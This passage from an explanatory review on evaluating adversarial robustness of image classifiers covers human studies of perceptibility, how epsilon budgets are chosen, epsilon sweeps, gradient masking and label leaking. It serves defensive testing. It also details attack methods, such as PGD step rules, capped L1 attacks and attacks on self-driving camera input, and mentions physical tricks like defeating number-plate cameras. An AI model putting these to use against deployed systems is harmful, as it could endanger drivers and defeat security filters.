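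Fazlija and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 346 participants. They tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. None has a pixel budget. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, along with six attention checks, on a scale from -2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

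Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked images are within 0.2 points of each other. In an ordinary test, the lack of a significant difference may only mean that there were too few participants. None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images by the standard of the equivalence test. The target was a model trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary model would have required.

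### When the true class changes

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change what people see within budgets that MNIST researchers commonly use. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm searched for a similar image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new class.

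| L-infinity budget | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Success by hand probably rises so steeply because a larger epsilon lets an editor both brighten new strokes and dim the original ones further. At 0.3, an editor can add a stroke of brightness 0.3 to a black background and dim the original white strokes to 0.7, so the new stroke is less than half as bright as the old ones. At 0.4, the new stroke can have brightness 0.4 and the old ones 0.6, so the new stroke is two thirds as bright.

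These images show a problem with robust accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label. One model in the study was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.4. On the algorithm's images at that budget, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but at this budget a model can score well on robust accuracy by ignoring changes that people can see.

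Models that better resisted ordinary attacks tended to do worse. On the images whose class the algorithm had changed at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. These percentages are based on few images, because the algorithm changed the class of only 21 out of 100.

The same problem occurs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual budget for colour images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy on the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and the three people later labelled the clean versions. Human accuracy was on average 25 percentage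 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the full test set. Some no longer showed any clear object. In the other 39% of invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

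Assuming people would correctly label every attacked image that the model got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, so 100% is not a realistic target at this budget. Removing the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The exact figures depend on three labellers who worked on the project, and on how willing they were to guess from 32 × 32 pixel images.

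Veerabadran and colleagues attacked larger photographs, of 256 × 256 pixels, and found much less effect on human labels. They used epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and participants made relatively few errors when they classified single images, even at 16. Image size may explain part of the contrast with CIFAR-10, but the model under attack probably matters too. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a highly robust network, and cite earlier evidence that attacks on such networks fool people more easily. As defences improve, people may therefore also misclassify a growing share of the images that still defeat those defences.

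A perturbation can also influence people without changing the label they give. In three of Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, each with about 390 participants, people chose between two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one of these experiments, the attack had pushed one version towards a class such as cat and the other towards a class such as truck. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. At an epsilon of 2, they chose the version pushed towards the class in the question 52% of the time, slightly but reliably more than chance, and the effect grew with epsilon. A neural network that had not been used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

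### Less visible attacks with similar success

Perturbations with equal norms can look very different, so an attack can sometimes become less visible without losing much of its success. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, using attacks with an L1 budget. These attacks tend to make large changes to a few values, so the researchers kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. They ran three attacks on six ordinary models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gave 18 combinations.

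In every combination, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate, and the median was 97%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The table shows the results of capping two of the attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier.

| Attack and cap | Success rate | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, no cap | 89.4% | 0.0155 | 0.0194 |
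| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 85.5% | 0.0049 | 0.0074 |
| FMN-L1, no cap | 90.1% | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 88.6% | 0.0025 | 0.0044 |

The attack has to respect the cap while it searches. On a CIFAR-10 model, APGD-L1 succeeded 92.2% of the time with a cap of 16/255 built into the search, but only 46.7% of the time when the researchers trimmed a finished perturbation to the same cap. Trimming removes part of the perturbation, and the attack can't compensate elsewhere.

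The results were less consistent on adversarially trained models. For two of the four, APGD-L1 needed the full range of pixel changes to keep 95% of its success. Shirian and colleagues do not claim that the changes in the capped images are invisible to people, since they measured only LPIPS and DISTS.

Large changes to a few pixels are not always obvious, either. For example, EAD images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model had high L-infinity distortion but looked only slightly altered.

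*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the camera images of simulated self-driving cars. The method, AFM, alters a compressed representation of the image, which a generative model then turns back into pixels. Its budget of 0.03 applies to that representation, so it is not comparable with a pixel epsilon. Raising the budget increased the success rate and LPIPS and lowered SSIM. Budgets above 0.03 added little success but clearly reduced image quality.

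The next table compares AFM with other attacks on TransFuser, one of the two driving systems, in ordinary highway scenes. An attack succeeded if it led to a collision, took the car off the road or moved it too far out of its lane.

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 0.708 | 0.370 |
| PGD | 92.0% | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| PerC-AL | 97.1% | 0.196 | 0.694 |
| DiffAttack | 60.1% | 0.871 | 0.165 |
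| AFM | 88.2% | 0.881 | 0.141 |

FGSM and AFM had almost the same success rate, but AFM's LPIPS was less than half as high. PerC-AL, which is meant to hide its changes in colour differences that people find hard to see, had by far the worst scores here. But it had the best SSIM of all the attacks, 0.973, in daytime scenes on the other driving system. An attack's images therefore need to be measured on the model under test, even if the attack is known for being subtle.

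*IAP* (2025), which covers attacks that change only a small patch of the image, is one of the few studies to test a less visible attack with human viewers. The 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, saw pairs of clean and attacked images and could answer that one, both or neither had been attacked. They correctly identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for an older patch attack and 4.2% for the new one. The second figure can be far below 50% because participants could answer that both images looked clean.

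## Deciding how large a change the test may allow

The limit on the change can decide whether an evaluator calls a defence strong or broken. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, trained with PGD at an epsilon of 0.3, kept about 90% accuracy under attack at the same epsilon. *Feature Squeezing* reports only 14.84% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.4 for a model trained by the same method.

### Purpose, norm and knowledge

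Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing a defence, and each suggests a different limit on the change. If the aim is to stop a real attacker, the limit should depend on what changes that attacker could make without being caught. If the aim is to find the worst failure that could occur by chance, the limit should cover the variation the system will meet in use. Attacks are useful here because random tests miss rare failures. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. If the aim is to compare a model with human vision, the limit should be the largest change at which people still name the right class.

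The norm should match how the attacker can alter the input. For yes-or-no features, for example, it makes more sense to limit how many change than how far each one moves. For images, every common norm excludes some changes that people would hardly notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the shift turns some edge pixels from black to white, which is the largest possible L-infinity distortion.

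The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge of how the defence works. They allow a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The attacker's knowledge affects how demanding a distortion limit is, since an attacker who does not know about a filter may need several times as much distortion as one who does.

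Limits on the attacker's effort are harder to justify than limits on the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 attack steps but not 1,000. Limits on the number of attempts can be more realistic. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after a single attempt to upload a prohibited image.

### Who sets the limit

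Carlini and colleagues let the designers of the defence decide how large a change to allow. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack breaks the claim only if its changes stay within that limit. An attack with an L-infinity distortion just under 0.1 would be worth publishing but would not count as a break, because its L2 distortion on MNIST could be as high as 2.8. An MNIST attack with an L-infinity distortion below about 0.053 would always fall within the L2 limit.

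The argument for this rule is that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a limit on how much the image may change. An attacker could refute the claim at once by painting a different object over the image, or the designers could make it impossible to refute by dismissing every successful attack as too visible.

The rule is weak because designers can choose a limit that makes their defence look better. For example, they can declare the budget they trained on and not mention that accuracy collapses just above it. Carlini and colleagues do ask designers to justify any limit on a norm, and they also value work that deliberately goes outside a declared limit. One of their examples is a 2017 paper in which Sharma and Chen attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model with changes that were small in the L1 norm but not in the L-infinity norm the model was trained for.

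Sharma and Chen attacked feature squeezing in 2018. The threat model in *Feature Squeezing* specifies the attacker's access and knowledge but sets no limit on the size of the change, so a stronger attack could not violate it. Sharma and Chen propose that testers use the greatest strength at which altered images still look similar to the originals.

Their proposal is closer to what users of a system care about than the usual settings, which often come from earlier experiments rather than from any real attacker. Sharma and Chen, for instance, started at a kappa of 10 because the feature-squeezing experiments had used it. If a defence fails at a kappa of 40 on images that look almost as good, its success at 10 should give users little reassurance. The proposal also works for CW and EAD, where kappa puts no limit on the distortion.

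Sharma and Chen relied on small random samples of images printed in their paper to judge whether images stayed similar. They report that EAD images showed minimal distortion, while iterative FGSM visibly distorted the MNIST digits at the settings that worked best. They ask in one place that images stay "visually similar" and in another that they stay "visually adversarial". The second standard seems looser, because they apply it to targeted images whose distortion they call more apparent.

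Judgements by eye can also disagree. Sharma and Chen describe CIFAR-10 images from iterative FGSM as minimally distorted at high epsilons, and their figure includes epsilons up to 0.5. Carlini and colleagues write that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The disagreement may be partly because iterative FGSM does not always use its whole budget. In Sharma and Chen's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the largest change averaged 0.30, but the L2 distortion of about 5.0 means that a typical pixel value changed by only 0.09.

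Choosing the strength by looking at the attacked images also has the problem that different defences lead to different images. Each defence would end up with its own limit, and the results would not be comparable.

*Feature Squeezing* makes the opposite objection, that an attack with no limit gives no useful measure of robustness because it can always force an error, often by producing an image that people find unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. The paper's example is an adaptive attack by He and colleagues. Its untargeted form beat the MNIST detector on 68% of images, but the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79. When the researchers clipped the changes at 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

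The objection is sound, but the 1% is probably too low. As Shirian and colleagues found with L1 attacks, an attack that respects a limit during its search can do much better than one whose changes are trimmed afterwards. An unlimited attack is also a useful check, because if it fails to reach 100% success, it is not working properly.

An evaluator can combine these positions. The limit should be a number fixed in advance, so that an attack can refute the claim, and evidence from viewers should support that number. The evaluator then uses the unlimited attack only to check that the attack code works.

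### Where the customary limits came from

Researchers first set small limits on the norm of a change so that the altered image would keep the original's label and nobody would have to label it again. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper has Goodfellow as a co-author, the 2014 work that introduced FGSM used this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. They write that the best solutions instead came from training directly for the chosen limit, and did not seem to carry over.

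On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 in 2017. *Feature Squeezing* describes 0.3 as a limit that many papers consider reasonable, but it cites only Mądry and colleagues, who did not test what people can see at that budget. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, which supports the limit. However, when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand at 0.3, people saw a different class in about a quarter of them.

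The limit also helps defences that round pixel values. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move either past 0.5, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original. *Feature Squeezing* gives this as the reason its rounding filter works so well. A high score at 0.3 may therefore depend on a property of MNIST that photographs do not share.

An L2 limit for MNIST needs its own justification. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. A defence cannot sensibly claim to resist changes that large, because they can turn one real digit into another. An epsilon of 0.3 allows an L2 distortion of up to 8.4, but reaching that maximum requires changing every pixel by 0.3.

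The 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10 also goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, but it was not yet standard in 2017. In *Feature Squeezing*, the FGSM images for CIFAR-10 had an L-infinity distortion of 0.016, or about 4/255, and the iterative FGSM images had half that. Both distortions were half as large on ImageNet. *Feature Squeezing* adjusted each attack until it fooled an undefended model with high confidence, so these budgets reflect how easily such models fail rather than what people can see.

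Later evidence for the 8/255 limit is mixed. Some people can detect changes of that size in photographs of faces. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on a very robust model made about 7% of the test images invalid. The limit is therefore too high to guarantee invisible changes, and slightly too high to guarantee that the original label still applies.

The convention of using 4/255 for ImageNet became common later. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, now ranks ImageNet models at 4/255 and CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, which gives researchers a reason to keep using both. The smaller epsilon does not make the ImageNet test easier, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. At 4/255, the L2 distortion of such an image can reach 6.1, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If the effect of a given epsilon grows with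 the square root of the number of inputs, as one estimate suggests, 4/255 on ImageNet has about 3.5 times the effect of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Somewhat better evidence supports 4/255 as a limit on visibility, since the volunteers looking for altered faces did no better than chance at that level. But that experiment tested only one attack, and it came years after the limit was in use.

The best reason to use a customary limit is that the results can be compared with earlier ones. A security claim also needs an argument about what an attacker would do.

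### When an attacker needs to go unseen

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five cases by what the altered input has to achieve. The table lists the cases, with an example of each where they found one.

| What the input must do | Example | Who sees or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Be indistinguishable from a given original | None found | Someone who could compare the two |
| Keep the content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers who want the stream to work |
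| Look like an ordinary input | Getting past a face-recognition camera that looks for banned people | Guards who watch for disguises |
| Carry a particular message or function | An advertisement in an image attached to spam | The recipient |
| Nothing beyond fooling the model | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face | Nobody |

Small norm limits come closest to the first case, where an attacker needs an indistinguishable change. It is the only case without an example. Gilmer and colleagues looked for one among real products and services, and in 2018 they found none that convinced them. They accept that subtlety can help an attacker, who may be able to deny what happened or use the same trick for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try a more obvious one or start from a different image.

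Examples that papers commonly use to justify small limits have the same problem. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could add specially designed stickers, but could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could alter a number plate to fool the software, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph would stop both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

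*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attack types and terms, also treats small changes as common but not essential: an attack "often" needs only a minimal perturbation. The real attacks it describes were not subtle. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

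They also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. These cases show that visible changes are enough for some attackers. They are weaker evidence that subtle attacks are rare, because people are less likely to discover a subtle attack that works.

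Raising epsilon in a small-change test does not make it cover these freer attacks. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model. They left the digit and a narrow border around it untouched and let the attack change the rest of the background in any way. The digit remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six.

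The background changes were so large that any norm limit wide enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits. An evaluator who wants to cover such attacks therefore has to describe the permitted changes directly, for example by stating which pixels the attack may alter.

Some attackers need no perturbation. Most tests give the attacker a random image, but someone who can choose the image may submit ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack" and argue that a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes a system less secure. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 12.7% of ordinary test images, compared with about 5% for the undefended CIFAR-10 model in *Feature Squeezing*.

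Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point in a separate part of the same paper. He argues that errors matter more to security if attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. The right balance then depends on how often attacks occur. In an example he cites, one defence was better than an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the tested method. Later work found flaws in the evaluation of that defence, so the exact figure is unreliable. An evaluator can still make the same calculation for any defence.

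Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that small norm limits do not match real threats well, but still consider them useful. A model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, although one that resists them may still fail against larger changes. The inference from failure is safest when the attacker can set pixel values directly. Someone who can only put stickers on a road sign may be unable to reproduce the changes that a digital attack found.

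### Choosing and justifying a limit

Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. An evaluator can choose a limit for a particular test as follows:

1. State the purpose of the test. For a security test, name the system, what the attacker wants and anyone who will see the image.
2. Decide what the altered image must keep: its original class, an ordinary appearance or a close match to the original.
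3. Choose a norm that fits the attacker's means. List plausible changes that it excludes, such as shifts, crops and new backgrounds, and test some of them separately. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping whole families of such changes out of the training data, to see how the defence copes with changes it has not met.
4. Find the highest limit that viewers support. Attack a reference model at several budgets, then show people a random sample of the results mixed with unaltered images. Ask them to name the class, judge whether the image looks genuine or compare it with the original, depending on the choice in step 2. Use a robust reference model, because attacks on robust models are more likely to change the class that people see.
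5. Fix the limit before attacking the defence under test. Include the customary limit as well if it is different, so that others can compare the results.
6. Run each attack so that it respects the limit during its search. CW and EAD have no such limit, so count any image that exceeds it as a failure.
7. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, and enough computing time that more would not improve the attack.

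Suppose a social media site wants to test a filter that blocks prohibited photographs of a particular person. The uploader has to keep the person recognisable but does not have to hide the alteration. If viewers recognise the person as reliably at 16/255 as in unaltered photographs, but not at 32/255, the evaluator could set the limit at 16/255. That is four times the usual ImageNet limit, so the evaluator should also report a result at 4/255. The uploader could also crop the photograph or replace its background. No value of epsilon accounts for those changes, so the evaluator would need to test them separately.

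## Sweeping epsilon: running gradient attacks at increasing budgets

An epsilon sweep runs the same attacks on the same images at a series of budgets and records the accuracy at each. The accuracy at the limit chosen in advance still determines whether a defence meets its claim. The accuracy at other budgets shows how close the defence is to failing and whether the attack works at all. For example, testing only at an epsilon of 0.3 would miss the collapse in the PGD-trained MNIST model's accuracy at 0.4.

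### Running the sweep

1. Draw a random sample of test images and use it at every budget. With 100 images, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 images the margin is about 3 points.
2. Choose a grid of budgets that starts at zero, includes the limit under test and goes well past it.
3. Scale the step size and the number of steps with epsilon, so that the iterative attack can use the whole budget.
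4. At each budget, run FGSM and an iterative attack with several random starts. Add a targeted version or a different loss function.
5. Double the number of steps at a few budgets, including the largest. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished, so double again.
6. Count an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack.
7. Continue until accuracy reaches zero or the level of random guessing.

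Sharma and Chen's attack on feature squeezing started at an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10, the values from the defence's own tests. Starting there saves time but can miss weaknesses at smaller budgets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) drew a random epsilon for each training image because they found that networks trained at one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value.

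The spacing between epsilon values also matters. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, increased epsilon from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which can show a collapse between 0.3 and 0.4 but not where in that interval it happens. A reasonable MNIST grid is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.32, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a tester could use 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32, 64 and 128 out of 255.

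The usual MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.4. If it starts from the original image, its results at epsilon 0.5 and 0.8 will be identical to those at 0.4, and the flat curve will look like robustness. With a random start, the steps must be able to cover twice epsilon, because a pixel that starts at the bottom of its permitted range has to travel that far to reach the top.

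The table applies three published rules to budgets of 8/255 and 32/255. The third comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020).

| Rule | Step size | Steps at 8/255 | Steps at 32/255 | Greatest distance a pixel can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 1/255 | 10 | 36 | 1.1 to 1.25 × epsilon |
| Sharma and Chen | epsilon/20 | 40 | 40 | 2 × epsilon |
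| Shaeiri and colleagues | 2/255 | 10 | 40 | 2.5 × epsilon |

The first rule works from the original image but not from every random start. All three rules ensure only that the attack can reach the edge of the budget, and finding the best point inside it may take many more steps. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, but mention a case that needed a million. They expect the number of steps to grow in proportion to the budget, so an attack that needs 100 steps at 8/255 may need 400 at 32/255.

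An adversarial example found at 4/255 is also within the budget at 8/255, so a tester can count each success at every larger budget too. Accuracy then can't rise as epsilon grows. The tester should first check whether accuracy rises in the raw results, because a rise is a useful warning of a faulty attack.

**Where to stop.** At an epsilon of 0.5, an attack can reduce accuracy to chance by turning every image grey. A good attack usually lowers it further, because it can look for a different wrong answer for each image. At an epsilon of 1, an attack can replace an image with any other, so it can make any classifier that gives more than one answer wrong on every image. A classifier that always gives the same answer stays at chance for every epsilon, including zero, so its accuracy on unmodified images is enough to identify it. Sharma and Chen got such a classifier when they retrained the MNIST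 model at an epsilon of 0.4 and above.

### What FGSM misses

*Feature Squeezing* compares FGSM and iterative FGSM on an undefended MNIST model. Both attacks changed pixels by up to about 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 46% of 100 images and iterative FGSM on 91%, even though the iterative attack caused less L2 distortion (4.76 against 5.91). The iterative attack was slower, but took only a hundredth of a second per image.

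The model was weaker than even the 91% figure indicated. A version of the CW attack designed for the L-infinity norm reached its chosen target class on all 100 images, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.25 for one choice of target and 0.28 for another. On CIFAR-10, FGSM succeeded on 85% of images at about 4/255, while iterative FGSM succeeded on 92% at half that budget.

FGSM can mislead a tester even more when the model was trained on one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, this way and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. All the attacks in the next table targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

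| Model and attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary model, iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarially trained, one step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarially trained, iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At 16/255, training appears to add 44 percentage points of accuracy under a one-step attack but less than one point under a many-step attack. The trained model's one-step results hardly change between 2/255 and 16/255, and it would be surprising if the model could resist an eightfold increase in the budget that well.

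An ordinary model's accuracy under a one-step attack can also rise as the budget grows. Here it rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, so a long step in that direction can overshoot. Mądry and colleagues tracked the loss along the paths of both attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original image, but PGD had always raised it more by the edge of the budget. The two attacks may therefore give similar accuracies at small budgets and different ones at larger budgets.

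### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues explain how training on one-step adversarial examples can produce it. The loss on these examples can be low either because the model has become robust to every change within the budget or because its loss surface has bent so that the one-step attack produces weak examples.

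Their measurements on Inception v3 suggest that adversarial training bent the loss surface. The one-step attack reached about 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary model, but only 7% on the adversarially trained model. Examples built on the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other networks, making the undefended Inception v4 wrong 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the ordinary model. If the training had only taught the model to recognise the attack, the examples should have remained just as harmful to Inception v4.

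Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% at the same total budget of 16/256. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient.

The table uses Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results to compare a masked model with a more robust one. It gives accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255 for three networks with the same architecture. The transferred images were made by running FGSM on a separate, ordinary network.

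| Training | No attack | FGSM | Transferred FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 21.3% | 4.1% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

The FGSM-trained network has the best score in the FGSM column and the worst in the PGD column. Images transferred from another network did far more damage to it than FGSM images made using the FGSM-trained network itself, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who uses another network. Against the PGD-trained network, transferred images are much weaker than a direct attack, as expected.

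In a sweep, gradient masking appears when accuracy under FGSM stays high and nearly flat as epsilon increases, while accuracy under an iterative attack drops steeply. Severe masking can also defeat the iterative attack, so Carlini and colleagues recommend attacks that transfer from another model or use no gradients.

### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network in the table was more accurate on attacked images (95.1%) than on clean ones (90.3%). Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A model trained on such images can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it.

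In ImageNet experiments, a model trained and tested on FGSM images had an accuracy of 76.6% without an attack, 86.2% at an epsilon of 2/255, 88.7% at 8/255 and 87.0% at 16/255. Label leaking therefore shows up in a sweep as accuracy that rises above its no-attack value as epsilon increases.

A small amount of label leaking may not show in overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM. At an epsilon of 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test images correctly only when the attack used the true label. The attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell and nobody had noticed the leaking.

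They advise testers to replace the true label with the model's prediction, or to aim one-step attacks at another class. In their experiments, label leaking disappeared with either change, and also under iterative attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step examples. Changing the label is therefore a less reliable remedy than adding an iterative attack.

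### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also begin partway through training. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on one-step adversarial examples suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how this kind of failure develops. Early in training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts. Later, PGD raised it much more at 8/255, and the loss surface had become sharply curved around the images.

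A sweep of the finished model looks the same as it does for other kinds of masking, with high FGSM accuracy and collapsed PGD accuracy. A tester needs versions of the model saved throughout training to find out when the failure happened. A developer who monitors only FGSM accuracy may keep a version from after the collapse because it scores better. Running PGD on a few hundred images at regular intervals during training would prevent this mistake.

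Adding a random step to FGSM during training does not always make a model robust to iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST model this way, and its accuracy was more than 90% against the same attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Mądry and colleagues note that within a small epsilon, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable training attack at such budgets.

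### Checking that the attack works

Carlini and colleagues list several results that any sound attack should produce. Most follow because one attacker can do everything another can, and more. The table also gives the most likely explanation when an attack does not produce one of these results.

| Expected result | Likely fault if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Success rises with the budget | The search gets worse at large budgets, or the steps do not scale with epsilon |
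| An iterative attack beats a one-step attack | The iterative attack has a bug or its steps are too large |
| A direct attack beats transfer and gradient-free attacks | The defence masks its gradients |
| A gradient attack beats random noise of the same size | The gradient carries little useful information |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| Accuracy is no better than chance at an epsilon of 0.5 | The attack misses examples that certainly exist |
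| An attack with no limit succeeds on every image | The attack code or the gradient is broken |

If the iterative attack does worse than FGSM, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting its loss after each step for a single image. The attack should make progress at nearly every step. If it does not, a smaller step size may help. For the comparison with noise, they recommend at least 10,000 random changes per image. If noise or a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, those images are the place to look for the fault.

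Accuracy that levels off above zero is another warning. Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted iterative attack reduced the ordinary Inception v3 to 31.4% accuracy at 2/255, but only to 25.9% at 16/255. The plateau came from the attack rather than the model, because an iterative attack targeting the least likely class reduced accuracy to 0.7% at the same budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks for this reason. Untargeted attacks often work by lowering the score of the correct class, and targeted ones by raising the score of another, so one can succeed where the other fails.

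Some published results break the limit at 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7. That paper tested its defence only with FGSM.

Shaeiri and colleagues obtained an impossible result themselves and investigated it. They trained an MNIST model for an epsilon of 0.5 and measured 80% accuracy with the PGD attack from training, when no model can beat chance. They then tried stronger searches at the same budget:

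- PGD with 1,000 steps of 0.01 lowered the accuracy to 30%.
- PGD with 2,000 steps that followed the gradient itself, instead of only its sign, lowered it to between 14% and 20%.

A perfect attack would have brought the score down to about 10% or less. The stronger attacks barely affected a similar model trained for an epsilon of 0.4, which suggests that its score was more reliable. When the researchers trained a new model for an epsilon of 0.5 against a PGD attack with smaller steps, it scored 30% against that attack instead of 80%, and even their original, weaker attack could now defeat it. Models can therefore overfit to a weak attack in multi-step training too, and a tester should not rely on the attack used to train the defence.

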